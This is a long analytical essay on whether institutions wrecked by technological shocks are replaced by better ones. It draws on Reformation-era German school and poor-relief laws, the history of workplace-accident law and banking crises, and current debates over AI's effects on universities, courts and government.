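# Do institutions wrecked by technological shocks get replaced by better ones?

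## What the question means and how history can answer it

Societies rely on institutions such as courts, schools, churches and newspapers, and a new technology or a sudden crisis can wreck one of them within a few years. A better or worse institution may then take over its work, or the work may go undone for a long time.

The Catholic Church lost its religious monopoly across much of Germany after Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of it in 1517 and printing presses spread his followers' ideas quickly and cheaply. *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2020) describes how ordinary citizens in some cities then pushed their councils to pass laws that made schooling free for the poor. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) found that princes, by contrast, took over the wealth of closed monasteries, and that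 new building shifted towards palaces and offices, with no similar shift towards schools and hospitals.

The question is topical again. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that artificial intelligence is wrecking institutions like the rule of law, universities and the free press. A reviewer at the legal site Jotwell says that some technology enthusiasts welcome this prospect.

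### The terms

This report uses *institution* to mean a lasting set of rules and roles that gets a social job done. Poor relief and court systems are examples. Scholars often define the word more broadly. North (1991), in *Institutions*, includes every constraint that people devise to structure their dealings, from taboos to constitutions. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions as "systems of established and prevalent social rules", which includes money, language and table manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* follows sociologists in adding roles, each with its own tasks. The narrower definition suits a question about replacement because we can check whether anybody still does the job.

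An *organisation* is one body working within an institution, as a single newspaper works within a free press. North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the players. Hodgson fairly objects that a firm or a trade union has its own internal rules and is therefore an institution too. The distinction is still useful, because a hospital can close without harming medical care if another nearby takes its patients.

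A *technological shock* is a new technology that spreads faster than the rules built around the old one can adjust. *Breakdown* is the point at which an institution can no longer do its main job, even if it still exists on paper. Institutions often keep their statutes after they break down, but as Hodgson puts it, "ignored laws are not rules".

American law on workplace accidents had reached roughly that state by 1900. An injured worker could still sue a negligent employer, as workers could long before there were factories, but most of the injured got nothing from that right. Over the nineteenth century, the courts had come to protect employers well by accepting the defences that the worker had taken on the risk with the job, had been careless, or had been injured in an accident caused by a fellow worker. In the first decade of the new century, insurers in New York reported paying out on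 one reported injury in eight.

Whatever takes over the job is the *successor institution*. Here it was workmen's compensation, which paid injured workers almost automatically and without a lawsuit. The *gap* is the number of years between a breakdown and a successor that works. The end of this gap is easy to date, because by the close of 1915 all but two of the heavily industrial states had a compensation law in force. The start is much harder to date, because accidents multiplied gradually as railways and factories spread. If the old law had stopped working by 1850, the gap is sixty-five years, but if it stopped working in 1870, the gap is forty-five. Any single figure therefore depends on a judgement about when the old institution failed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the sociologist William F. Ogburn's idea that culture lags behind technology, notes that critics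 raised a similar objection, attacking the idea as subjective.

### Better by what yardstick, and at what date

Most institutions do several jobs, and a successor may pick up one and drop another. Before 1517 the Catholic Church offered salvation to believers and, as Cantoni and colleagues stress, legitimacy to rulers, who gave it land, tax exemptions and power in return. It also ran schools, poor-houses and hospitals. The Reformation greatly benefited princes who wanted legitimacy in exchange for fewer concessions, but it may have hurt paupers who had depended on the local monastery. Saying that an institution works therefore raises the question of whom it works for. That question arises even if one rejects the view of some sociologists, found in Marxist and Foucauldian accounts mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the main function of institutions is to serve as instruments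 of power.

The answer can also depend on when we judge. Wittenberg passed the first of the new city laws in 1522, but Dittmar and Meisenzahl find that cities with and without such laws built new schools at a similar rate until the 1540s. Someone counting new schools in 1535 would have correctly seen no difference and concluded that the reform had achieved nothing. By 1800, however, the cities with the laws had grown significantly larger than the others.

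So "better" needs a yardstick and a date. Five questions, put to every case, supply the yardstick:

1. Is the old job done?
2. For how many people is it done?
3. Who can hold the successor to account?
4. How long was the gap?
5. What was lost during it?

A successor can do well on one of these and badly on another. The German city laws set up an audited chest for public and church money and sent inspectors into the schools, partly to check that the teachers turned up. That is a strong record on accountability for money and staff. But the cities also investigated the households that received poor relief, and the same laws forbade gambling and drunkenness. A family that the investigators thought undeserving could presumably be denied relief, so how many people the new relief reached has to be judged separately from how honestly officials ran it.

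No formula combines the five answers into a single score. A school system that reaches twice as many children as its predecessor, but only after a gap of fifty years, is better on the second question and much worse on the fourth. People who agree on all the facts may still weigh those two results differently.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a breakdown "turned out well" may mean that people were better off a century or two later, that the breakdown caused the improvement, or that the improvement was worth the losses people suffered in between. The first claim can be tested by comparing two dates. The second requires a *counterfactual*, an account of what would have happened without the shock, or if people had reformed the old institution instead of letting it break. The third requires all of that, plus a count of the losses and a moral judgement.

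An invented town shows how much the three can differ. Every year 100 children there reach school age, and a school run by a guild takes 40 of them. A new machine ruins the guild, and the school shuts. Thirty years later the council opens a public school that takes 70 children a year, so schooling has plainly improved.

How much of that is due to the breakdown depends on what the guild would otherwise have done. If its school would have kept taking 40 children a year, the new school teaches 30 more a year. The thirty years without a school left 1,200 children without schooling, and the new school needs forty years to make up that number. If the guild had been about to add a classroom and raise its intake to 60, the gain is only 10 a year, the loss is 1,800 children, and making up the loss takes 180 years. And if a reform on offer at the time would have raised the intake to 75, the breakdown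 left the town permanently worse off than it could have been, even though the new school is much better than the old one.

The verdict depends entirely on a number that nobody in the town ever observed. The calculation also makes breakdown look better than it should, because it offsets one child's lost schooling with another child's gain. The 1,200 who missed out do not benefit when other people's great-grandchildren learn to read. Whether a gain to later generations can justify a loss to an earlier one is a moral question that better data will not settle.

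The two counterfactuals also suit different purposes. Comparing what happened with "no shock at all" is right for finding out what the technology did. People deciding whether to defend an institution or let it go are better served by a comparison with reform, because the technology is usually coming anyway.

### Natural experiments

Researchers cannot rerun the past to see what would have happened without a change, so they look for places that experienced it and similar places that did not. A *natural experiment* is a historical accident that makes this comparison possible by exposing only some of the places to the change.

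In a hypothetical valley, twenty market towns each have 40 of every 100 children in school. A new machine is spreading up the valley when a landslide blocks the road and keeps it out of ten of the towns. Fifty years later, 65 of every 100 children are in school in the towns with the machine, compared with 55 in the towns without it. Someone who looked only at the towns with the machine would credit it with the whole rise of 25. But 15 of that rise would have happened anyway, as it did in the blocked towns, so the machine added 10.

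That subtraction is valid only if, before the landslide, schooling was changing in the same way in the towns on either side of it, and if the landslide affected schooling only by keeping the machine out. If it also buried a few schoolhouses in the towns without the machine, the comparison will make the machine's effect on schooling look better than it was.

Cantoni and Yuchtman (2020), in *Historical Natural Experiments*, trace the rise of natural experiments in economics to studies such as one of the American draft lottery in the Vietnam War. The lottery picked men by date of birth, which let an economist measure how military service affected their later earnings. Cantoni and Yuchtman see an advantage in studying older events because enough time has passed for the effects to work through a whole economy, which a trial lasting a few years can seldom show. Dittmar and Meisenzahl use plague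 outbreaks in the early 1500s as a natural experiment. The outbreaks struck some cities and spared others in the same region, and they discredited the local elites, many of whom fled. Currie (2010), in *Tests in Time*, compares the approach to the observational sciences, where laboratory experiments are often impossible.

Bourgeois-Gironde and Monnet criticise the approach for treating historical events as though they were laboratory experiments. A chemist changes one thing at a time, but the Reformation changed doctrine, landholding and law within a generation. A sound comparison of places may therefore show that these changes together had an effect without showing which of them caused it.

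Researchers also choose cases partly because they suit the available methods. Cantoni and Yuchtman acknowledge that a study of forced labour in the mines of colonial Peru suited its method because the zone of forced labour had a sharp edge. Other colonial institutions may have been just as important but had no such edge. The breakdowns with the best evidence are therefore not a fair sample of all breakdowns.

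### Survivorship bias

Records create a similar distortion called *survivorship bias*, the error of judging breakdowns only by the societies that survived them and wrote the history.

Suppose the same technological shock hits 100 small kingdoms, leaving 30 with better institutions and 70 with worse ones. All 30 successes keep their archives, but neighbours conquer 50 of the failures and burn their papers. A historian who reads every surviving archive will find 30 successes among 50 kingdoms and conclude that shocks lead to improvement 60 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

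North wrote that economic history is overwhelmingly a story of economies that never produced the rules needed for sustained growth. Even careful studies can over-represent the successes. Dittmar and Meisenzahl's main comparison covers 239 cities with a recorded population for 1800, so it leaves out any town that passed the new laws and then withered away. They examine this problem and find that passing the laws helps to explain which towns grew into cities with population records. This supports their view that the laws helped towns to grow, but it also means that the effect they set out to measure partly determined which cities were in the comparison.

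### Why financial crises and a political upheaval belong in the comparison

Several of the cases that bear on the question involve no new technology. Most are banking crises, and one is a political upheaval, the French occupation of parts of Germany in the age of Napoleon. They are included because they too break institutions fast, often faster than a machine does, and because they left good data. A bank fails on a known day and leaves ledgers behind. An occupying army replaces the laws only in the territory it reaches, so the places just beyond can serve as the comparison. These two subjects have been paired before. According to Harvard Magazine's *Applying "natural experiments" to the study of history* (2010), a book edited by Jared Diamond and James Robinson gathers eight quantitative studies of the past and covers both banking in the Americas and Napoleon's legacy.

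Financial crises are only partly comparable to technological shocks. After a panic, people still want somewhere to keep their savings, and a new bank can do the old bank's job in much the same way. A technological shock may change the job itself or remove the income that paid for it. Financial crises are therefore a better guide to how long rebuilding takes, and who bears the losses in the meantime, than to whether anyone will rebuild an institution whose technology is obsolete.

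## The arguments for welcoming AI-driven breakdown, and their critics

Most writers who welcome the prospect of AI wrecking institutions either accept the damage for the sake of a larger goal or believe that the institution in question had already failed. Hardly any want the destruction for its own sake. Several of these writers appeal to history, above all to the printing press, so their arguments depend partly on what happened after earlier breakdowns.

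### Cowen and the printing press

The economist Tyler Cowen set out his case in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He was answering people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and he treats upheaval in society as a cost worth accepting. His argument has four premises:

1. Printing helped to bring about the Wars of Religion and the bloodshed of the seventeenth century, and later it spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. It also made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. Anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.
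2. Nobody at the start of printing could foresee where it would lead, and nobody can foresee where AI will lead. Every detailed story about the future, including a story of catastrophe, is therefore unlikely.
3. Most living Americans have known only American dominance abroad and slow technological change at home. Those conditions are ending whatever anyone decides about AI.
4. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other dangers, and a society that turns it down may get the upheaval without the benefits.

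Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Cowen's strongest argument is that stability is ending anyway. If he is right, a country that refuses AI will not get back the calm of the 1990s, and critics who compare AI with that calm are using the wrong baseline. But this does not settle how institutions should respond. Someone can accept that AI is coming and still try to reform the courts before they fail. Cowen supports work on making AI systems safer and has helped to fund it.

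He is confident that printing was worth the upheaval, but the answer depends on who is asked. His readers enjoy the science and industry he credits to the press, while a German farmer whose village burned in 1635 might well have refused to accept that loss in exchange for them.

The favorable verdict on printing is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict a technology's long-run effects. If that claim is true, one technology that turned out well is weak evidence about the next. Cowen can reply that he makes the same point about fire, so he has more than one example. A longer record would help him, but only if it were free of survivorship bias.

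### Breaking the university to fix it

The most open enthusiasm for collapse is about universities. *AI Could Fix Higher Education by Breaking It*, published in April 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that American higher education is dysfunctional and that reformers have failed for decades to change it. It says that students who hand their papers, notes and homework to AI are making college "maximally pointless", and concludes that AI could quickly do what the reformers could not, by opening up the chance of a "different, better equilibrium".

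An *equilibrium* is a situation that lasts because nobody gains by changing alone. Employers ask for degrees because able applicants have them, and able applicants get degrees because employers ask for them. A single college that scrapped its essays and grades would only hurt its own graduates. On this reading, reform fails because colleges attempt it one at a time, whereas AI makes degrees less informative everywhere at once, which frees everyone to try something else.

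That is a serious argument, but it holds only if colleges are already close to pointless, and the evidence on that is unclear. The think tank cites a 2023 survey in which nearly half of college students said that AI had done all or most of an assignment, and a 2025 survey in which a quarter said they used AI to complete assignments. The later figure is lower, so the surveys presumably asked different questions and cannot show a trend. *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the largest study so far put AI cheating at 9 per cent, but the data came from spring 2024, when the tools wrote much worse. One contributor to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025) thought the changes to campus life still felt modest.

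A bigger weakness is that the collapse of the old equilibrium does not determine the new one. Other writers who welcome the end of the present university hope for different successors. In *Let AI eat the universities*, a Spectator article, Dee (2026) wants one that is smaller, weirder, more expensive and probably much better. Her model is Oxford in 1890, when it had fewer than 3,000 students and undergraduates defended a weekly essay in conversation with a tutor. She thinks most people neither want nor need such an education. She accepts that a university of this kind would serve very few people, though it would teach them well.

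Persuasion's *The University As We Know It Is Finished* predicts that AI will end the "multiversity", the large modern university that the administrator Clark Kerr championed, and that its parts will separate. The writer thinks this could allow a return to classical education and attentive teaching, but only if universities understand what is happening and move confidently towards a new model. That condition is hard to meet, because universities would have to plan well while they are breaking down.

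A milder position does not require collapse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing in the Chronicle forum, argued that the crisis could set off long-overdue changes if universities take the opportunity. Lyons (2026), a university administrator, welcomes in *AI Poses Opportunities, Risks for Higher Education* that AI has exposed how far colleges rely on exams, term papers and grades as stand-ins for learning. Both describe reform under pressure, during which someone still teaches the enrolled students. Outright breakdown would leave those students without teaching, and the Foundation for American Innovation itself concedes that coasting through college is bad for students' minds.

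### Cochrane's reply to Acemoglu

The economists Daron Acemoglu and John Cochrane disagree about whether governments should try to limit such damage. Their dispute starts from *creative destruction*, the idea, popularized by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that innovations continually displace older technologies and industries. Acemoglu, writing in the Diplomatic Courier in April 2024, accepts that societies stagnate if they constantly resist this process. But he objects when technology entrepreneurs treat the destruction as a benefit, because he sees it as a harm that people can often reduce.

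He offers three principles for doing so. First, help for those who lose out must come at the start. Second, nobody should assume that a particular disruption is inevitable, because developers could design AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Third, social relations are so complex that disrupting them has unintended effects. In his view, social media companies poisoned public debate without meaning to, by moving fast and asking forgiveness later.

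Cochrane answered that September in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, an essay for a Stanford collection called *The Digitalist Papers* (2024). He agrees that social relations are complex and that AI's consequences are unforeseen, but draws the opposite conclusion, because regulators cannot prevent what they cannot foresee. He adds that most public policy slows innovation to protect existing arrangements, and that taking decisions away from entrepreneurs violates property rights and the rule of law. Societies have always adapted through competition, he argues, with governments enforcing the law and people fixing problems as they occur, so we should relax and let AI develop.

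Cochrane also uses printing as an example. In a passage reprinted by the blog Managerial Econ (2024), he grants that the Reformation brought a century of disastrous warfare, but says nobody saw it coming and asks whether more censorship would have been good. Few people would say yes, but there were other choices besides censoring the press and leaving society to cope. Some German cities responded to the upheaval by passing laws for free schooling, without having predicted it or banned books to prevent it.

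Cochrane's appeal to our ignorance of the future is a good objection to detailed rules against specific harms, but a poor one to measures that work whatever happens, such as a safety net or retraining for people who lose their jobs. Acemoglu mainly has such measures in mind when he talks about helping the losers. Cochrane is more convincing on Acemoglu's call for "a proper balance" between innovation and democratic input, because he fairly asks who would set the balance and Acemoglu does not say.

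Cochrane's remedy also relies on the institutions at risk. He wants to strengthen civil society, the media and universities so that they can detect and correct problems. He therefore does not favour letting them collapse. If AI disabled them first, society would have fewer people able to notice the damage.

### Hammond's forecast of hollowed-out government

Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) is mainly a forecast, in which private bodies replace much of the state. It can look like another welcome for breakdown because Hammond finds some advantages in the change, but he dislikes where he expects it to end.

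Hammond begins with a thought experiment in which cheap glasses suddenly let everyone see through walls and clothes. A society built on the assumption that walls block sight would stop working, even though nobody had attacked its institutions. People could drop their ideas of privacy, line their walls and clothes with lead, or accept a powerful state that inspects everybody's glasses. He thinks AI is similar because it extracts information from signals that used to be noise, such as the way someone walks.

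The forecast rests on *transaction costs*, which are the costs, beyond the price, of finding a partner, bargaining, checking that the other side delivers, and enforcing the agreement if it does not. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because hiring staff saves on these costs compared with contracting out every task. The second essay applies the idea to governments. Residents and factories could in theory negotiate over all pollution, but it is far cheaper for a government to tax polluters.

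Hammond argues that AI will cut transaction costs dramatically, that private organisations will adopt it faster than governments, and that constitutional rights will stop governments, but mostly not private bodies, from using its most intrusive forms. If governments change as slowly as usual, he expects them to break up or shrink to a few core tasks, with private providers taking over the rest.

His small-scale example is the taxi. In cities like New York, he writes in the third essay, taxis went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years once apps could match riders with drivers and track drivers' ratings. Competing companies now govern a market that a public commission used to govern. Passengers still get rides, with shorter waits, and service was hardly interrupted. The new system does less well on accountability, because passengers can switch apps but cannot vote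 out the people who write the apps' rules. Hammond mentions violent resistance to the change but does not count what the old drivers lost.

The best historical evidence Hammond cites points towards bigger government. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 and found that railways and the telegraph enlarged it by making distant officials easier to monitor. Hammond acknowledges the problem and leaves open whether AI will expand bureaucracy or shrink it. His prediction of a weaker state therefore depends on governments being slower and more constrained than everyone else.

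His forecast is unusually easy to check because it has dates, though most of them have not yet arrived. For 2024 to 2027 he predicted that most online content would become synthetic, that news media and Hollywood would fight AI over copyright, that companies would automate much of their paperwork, and that self-spreading AI programs would leak onto the internet and infect computers. The copyright fight began early, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. He was also right that security would worsen, but so far self-spreading programs have not been the cause. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks in the autumn of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), but the attackers were people pairing automated tools with cheap AI models.

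Hammond's later predictions concern institutions. Between 2032 and 2035, courts swamped by AI-assisted lawsuits push disputes into private arbitration, and private rating systems displace government inspectors. Between 2036 and 2039, families leave public schools in large numbers. After 2040, cities turn themselves into company towns, and the United States is a failed state apart from scattered pockets of good order. It is too early to know whether these predictions are right, but one assumption behind them, that government stands still while the private sector moves, already looks doubtful. In 2025 the federal Department of Government Efficiency quickly pushed AI into agencies, though this was hardly the careful reform Hammond wanted.

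Hammond wants institutions to evolve together with AI. He borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly matched in strength. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak cannot protect its citizens. The scenario in his third essay ends in about 2045, with engineers about to switch on a superintelligent machine and no government left that could stop them. The danger is that early AI may destroy the institutions a society needs to handle later, more powerful AI. This could make a long gap between old institutions and new ones more harmful, because a second shock may arrive before anybody has repaired the damage from the first.

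### The critics

Hartzog and Silbey agree with the enthusiasts that AI will break institutions, but they expect nothing good to follow. They argue from *affordances*, the features of a thing that encourage some uses and discourage others. They think AI systems encourage people inside institutions to do three damaging things.

The first is to hand over expertise. Staff lose practice at the work AI gets right, so nobody passes the skill on to a successor, and they must spend time finding and repairing what it gets wrong. Hartzog and Silbey support this partly by claiming that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas, but later evidence counts against that claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that it introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in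 *The Mathocalypse*. Their main point about expertise still holds, and may even be stronger, because people have more reason to stop practising a skill when the machine is better at it.

AI also cuts short decision-making. Hartzog and Silbey imagine officials who tell a taxpayer that she owes $100,000 because a new system calculated it, but who cannot explain how. She has no reasoning to contest, and the officials lose the chance to object that the rule is unjust. Institutions adapt partly through such objections, so automation that removes them makes an institution rigid as well as unaccountable.

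Finally, AI separates people from each other. Institutions depend on colleagues who trust one another and can disagree in good faith. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague. Afterwards, 42 per cent saw that colleague as less trustworthy, and half saw them as less capable. The survey shows that people resent bad work, as they did before AI, which is weak evidence that a profession will collapse.

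Hartzog and Silbey know of proposals for using AI in public offices safely, with clear human responsibility and checks that staff can carry out. They reject these proposals because they expect people under pressure to save money or finish quickly to take shortcuts. Much of their argument depends on that prediction. If organisations can maintain such safeguards, AI need not be the "death sentence" Hartzog and Silbey call it.

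Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that the paper he is responding to compares AI with institutions as they ought to work, not as they do. He makes this point in the abstract of his response, which is reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for instance, is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman wants people to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of AI, and does not want institutions to break.

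His question is just as awkward for the enthusiasts. Hartzog and Silbey compare real AI with an ideal university, but those who argue for breaking the university compare the existing one with an ideal successor. A fair test would compare the university as it is, the university after a feasible reform, and whatever would probably replace it if it collapsed.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point. He values Hartzog and Silbey for treating institutions as social processes held together by roles, rules and commitment, and not just as producers of outputs. But he doubts that AI started the trouble. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a department separate from their own, and the publisher gave in. To Horwitz, this showed that respect for institutional roles had already weakened,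 and he compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. If he is right, keeping AI out would not restore healthy institutions, and dating the breakdown from AI's arrival would put its start too late.

In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, the political scientist Munger doubts that universities will collapse at all. Oxford has kept teaching since the eleventh century by repeatedly reinventing itself. About a decade ago, enthusiasts expected free online courses to transform higher education, and Munger notes that Cowen was among the keenest. Universities survived because they do more than deliver information.

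He worries that universities will survive in a worse form. Academics might ban AI to protect their way of life and become "a sort of dockworkers union of knowledge". Or they might use it to produce far more papers than anyone reads. One researcher has already claimed that AI more or less designed and carried out a publishable study over a weekend. Either way, universities could neglect work that hardly anyone else has the patience for, such as measuring public opinion in the same way for decades. Such a university would keep its buildings, degrees and endowment but lose one of its main jobs. It would also take the place a successor might have filled, so the fresh start enthusiasts hope for would never come.

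Farrell and Shalizi (2026) more directly criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve the "dross and cruft" of human institutions and leave pure progress behind. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, classes AI with markets and bureaucracies as a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. If they are right, whatever replaces a court or a college will have its own rules and people in charge, and those may be better or worse than the old ones.

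### The history these arguments need

The welcoming arguments rest on claims about the past that historical cases can test. No single author needs all of them.

1. The old institution could not have reformed itself in time. The case for breaking the university depends on this, and a workable reform that contemporaries had within reach would count against it.
2. The breakdown itself made room for something better, and the improvement would not have come without it.
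3. The successor did the old job for at least as many people. Dee is willing to give this up, but anyone who promises a gain for society as a whole is not.
4. The gap was short enough, and the losses in it small enough, for the later gains to be worth having. Cowen takes this for granted when he says that anyone would choose the press.
5. Competition and ordinary law put harms right as they appeared. Cochrane's advice to relax would look much weaker if long gaps ended only when governments deliberately wrote new rules.
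6. Enough other institutions kept working to notice the damage and build a replacement. Cochrane counts on this, and Hammond fears that it will fail.
7. Where private bodies took over public work, the people who depended on them could still hold them to account.
8. Good outcomes were typical of breakdowns in general, and not only of the ones whose survivors left records.

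## Schools and poor relief after the Reformation in German cities and England

Cowen and Cochrane both use the printing press as their example of an upheaval worth having. Of the institutions it helped to break, the Catholic Church in Germany is the best documented. What happened to the Church's schools, hospitals and poor relief there varied widely. Over a hundred cities passed laws that put their councils in charge of these services, most of them within thirty years, but many princes kept a large part of the Church's wealth for themselves. In England, the crown closed the monasteries in four years, and the country had no working national system of poor relief until the end of the century.

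### What the Church provided

The Church could do so much because it was extremely rich. Cantoni and colleagues cite estimates that it controlled about a third of the farmland in the principality of Württemberg and about a quarter in the lordship of Ruppin. It also collected tithes and fees for the sacraments. Part of this income supported the schools, poor-houses and hospitals, and part paid for projects like St Peter's Basilica in Rome, begun in 1506. These figures do not show how many children the Church taught or how many paupers it fed, so any comparison with what came later rests on weak evidence.

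Rulers depended on the Church's endorsement. In 1077 the emperor Henry IV stood barefoot in the snow at Canossa to beg Pope Gregory VII to lift his excommunication. Lords fought constantly with the Church over land, taxes and appointments, but they had no rival church to turn to.

### How printing helped to break the monopoly

Gutenberg's press was at work in Mainz by about 1450, but the Church kept its monopoly for nearly seventy years afterwards, so printing alone did not end it. Over those decades it became much cheaper to reach readers. In a summary of their research for LSE Business Review, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century. At that rate, a book that cost 100 coins would cost about 9 a hundred years later.

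Luther then taught readers that faith alone brings salvation, and he cut the sacraments from seven to two, so believers needed fewer services from priests. Excommunication no longer frightened people who agreed with him. Rulers could now get religious backing from Protestants as well as the Catholic Church, and on better terms.

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimates that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Because rich, literate cities might have welcomed both printers and reformers, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where European printing began, to estimate the effect of the press itself. This method assumes that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only by making an early press more or less likely, but cities near Mainz may have shared other things, such as trade routes. Boerner,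 Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, also found that the press encouraged Protestantism, in an analysis that included mechanical clocks. The later result is only partly independent because Rubin worked on both studies.

Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* examines competition among printers as well as whether a city had a press. Moving books between cities was very expensive, so readers depended on local firms, and many cities had only one. According to the LSE summary, an additional firm lowered local book prices by 25 per cent and pushed printers to offer something their rivals did not. Protestant ideas spread most in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517, and these cities were also more likely to pass new laws on schooling and welfare.

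Those cities might have been unusually open-minded to begin with. Dittmar and Seabold address this by using the deaths of printers, which could open a closed local market to newcomers at times unrelated to religion. They still found the relationship. The effect of the press therefore depended partly on whether one firm or several controlled local printing.

### What the city laws required

Many cities took over the Church's social work through a *church ordinance* (*Kirchenordnung*), a municipal law that put schools, poor-houses and hospitals under the council's control. Dittmar and Meisenzahl read the texts of these laws and found that 103 of the 239 cities they studied adopted one that lasted.

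The ordinances made schooling compulsory, and free for the poor. Boys typically started at six or seven and stayed for five or six years, with lessons from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. and a break for lunch. Most curricula did not mention reading the Bible. The main purpose was to train administrators, or what Luther called "men to govern", and officials toured towns and villages looking for clever boys. The legal requirement does not mean that every child attended. Girls had much less to gain because of the emphasis on training future officials.

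The *common chest* was a locked box of money. Under Wittenberg's ordinance of 1522, all church income went into a single fund, which paid for the care of the poor and sick and helped the children of poor parents through school and university. Poor relief in the cities could include a hospital bed or free treatment by a physician, surgeon, apothecary or midwife.

These provisions depended on each other. A city that promised free treatment needed honest people to run the fund, and its new schools were supposed to produce them. Dittmar and Meisenzahl think this is why the arrangement lasted.

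### Citizens forced the councils to act

City councils seldom wanted these reforms. In Wittenberg, popular pressure drove the council to defy the local prince and pass the ordinance while Luther was under house arrest 200 kilometres away. The rich families who ran Augsburg stayed loyal to the Catholic Church, and the council tried to remain neutral until artisans' riots made that impossible. Zwickau's council tried and failed to suppress protests in 1524 and adopted the Reformation in law in 1529. In northern cities such as Rostock and Lübeck, citizens with no share in government forced the change through in something close to a coup.

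Where citizens did not push for new laws, or the elite placated them with a compromise, a city could become Protestant without changing its institutions. Bautzen became Protestant, but its Catholic bishop signed a contract to share the cathedral, and the city never passed the new laws. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, report that fewer than 55 per cent of the cities that turned Protestant passed them.

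Most of the cities that adopted such laws had passed their first one by 1545. War between Protestant and Catholic princes then largely stopped the spread of these laws, and the peace of 1555 more or less ended it. Counting from 1517, the gap before the first law was at most 28 years for most adopting cities. It was shorter if the old system kept working for some years after Luther's criticisms appeared, as it presumably did in many places. Opening schools took more time after the laws passed. New school building rose only in the 1540s, but this may overstate the delay because many of these cities put schools into old Church buildings.

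Education suffered in the meantime. Cantoni and colleagues note that the number of university degrees fell after 1517, as students left to follow preachers, and recovered once princes began to support the universities. The losses among schoolchildren and paupers are much harder to trace because neither group appears in degree registers.

### Plague as a natural experiment

The cities that passed ordinances may already have differed from those that did not. A town full of ambitious merchants, for example, might have demanded schools and also grown quickly for other reasons. To account for this, Dittmar and Meisenzahl use the plague outbreaks, which struck erratically. Mainz and Frankfurt, less than 50 kilometres apart, had outbreaks at different times.

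A plague outbreak could kill a quarter of a town, and survivors resented the leaders who had fled. In 1533 the reformer Andreas Osiander scolded Nuremberg's council for abandoning the city in earlier outbreaks. Newcomers replaced the dead and gained political rights after five to ten years. Angry townspeople had no political programme until the Reformation, when reformers had a draft law ready that included care for plague victims.

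Each additional plague outbreak between 1500 and 1522 raised a city's chance of adopting an ordinance by about 14 percentage points. Hannover, which escaped plague in those years, followed the same pattern later, with an outbreak in 1535 and an ordinance in 1536.

The method works only if these laws were the only way plague affected a city's later growth. That is a demanding assumption, because a disease that kills a quarter of the workers also raises wages and changes families. If these effects caused the later growth, outbreaks in other periods should have caused it too. Dittmar and Meisenzahl checked each quarter-century from 1350 to 1599. Apart from the Black Death period, only the outbreaks of 1500–1524 clearly predict a larger city in 1800. They also found that the early outbreaks did not make cities more likely to adopt elections, citizens' assemblies or guild seats on the council,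 any of which could have helped growth.

The test is good, but it does not firmly establish that the Reformation-era outbreaks played a special role, though this is plausible. The estimate for 1475–1499 is about as large as the one for 1500–1524 before adding controls, and it is too imprecise to be statistically distinguished from the later one.

### Skilled people and city size

To measure skills, Dittmar and Meisenzahl counted over 3,000 people in the *Deutsche Biographie*, a dictionary of notable figures in German history. After 1520, the average city with an ordinance attracted 8.5 notable migrants, compared with 2.0 for a city without one. This gap overstates the ordinances' effect, because the cities that adopted them were already attracting about three times as many migrants as the others before 1520, though the numbers were tiny. After accounting for each city's earlier migration,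 the ordinances' estimated effect was an increase of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The number of notable people born in these cities also rose, but more slowly.

Officials, clergy and teachers came first, and notable business people became more common only later. This order fits the aims of the laws and makes it more likely that the new schools and better administration helped commerce, and less likely that a commercial boom paid for the schools.

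The migrants came overwhelmingly from smaller towns, and hardly any of the net movement was out of cities without such laws, so the adopting cities did not simply draw talent from rival cities. But some of their gain may have been a loss to the small towns that the recruiters visited. A dictionary of notable people is also weak evidence of whether a weaver's children could read.

By 1800 the cities with ordinances were on average 57 per cent larger than those without. Much of this gap reflects earlier advantages, since cities that were already large in 1500 were more likely to adopt ordinances. With controls for earlier size, region and other characteristics, the adopting cities were about 27 to 45 per cent larger (estimates of 0.24 to 0.37 on a logarithmic scale). The very largest cities gained nothing measurable from the laws, possibly because the difficulty of bringing in food from far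 away limited their growth.

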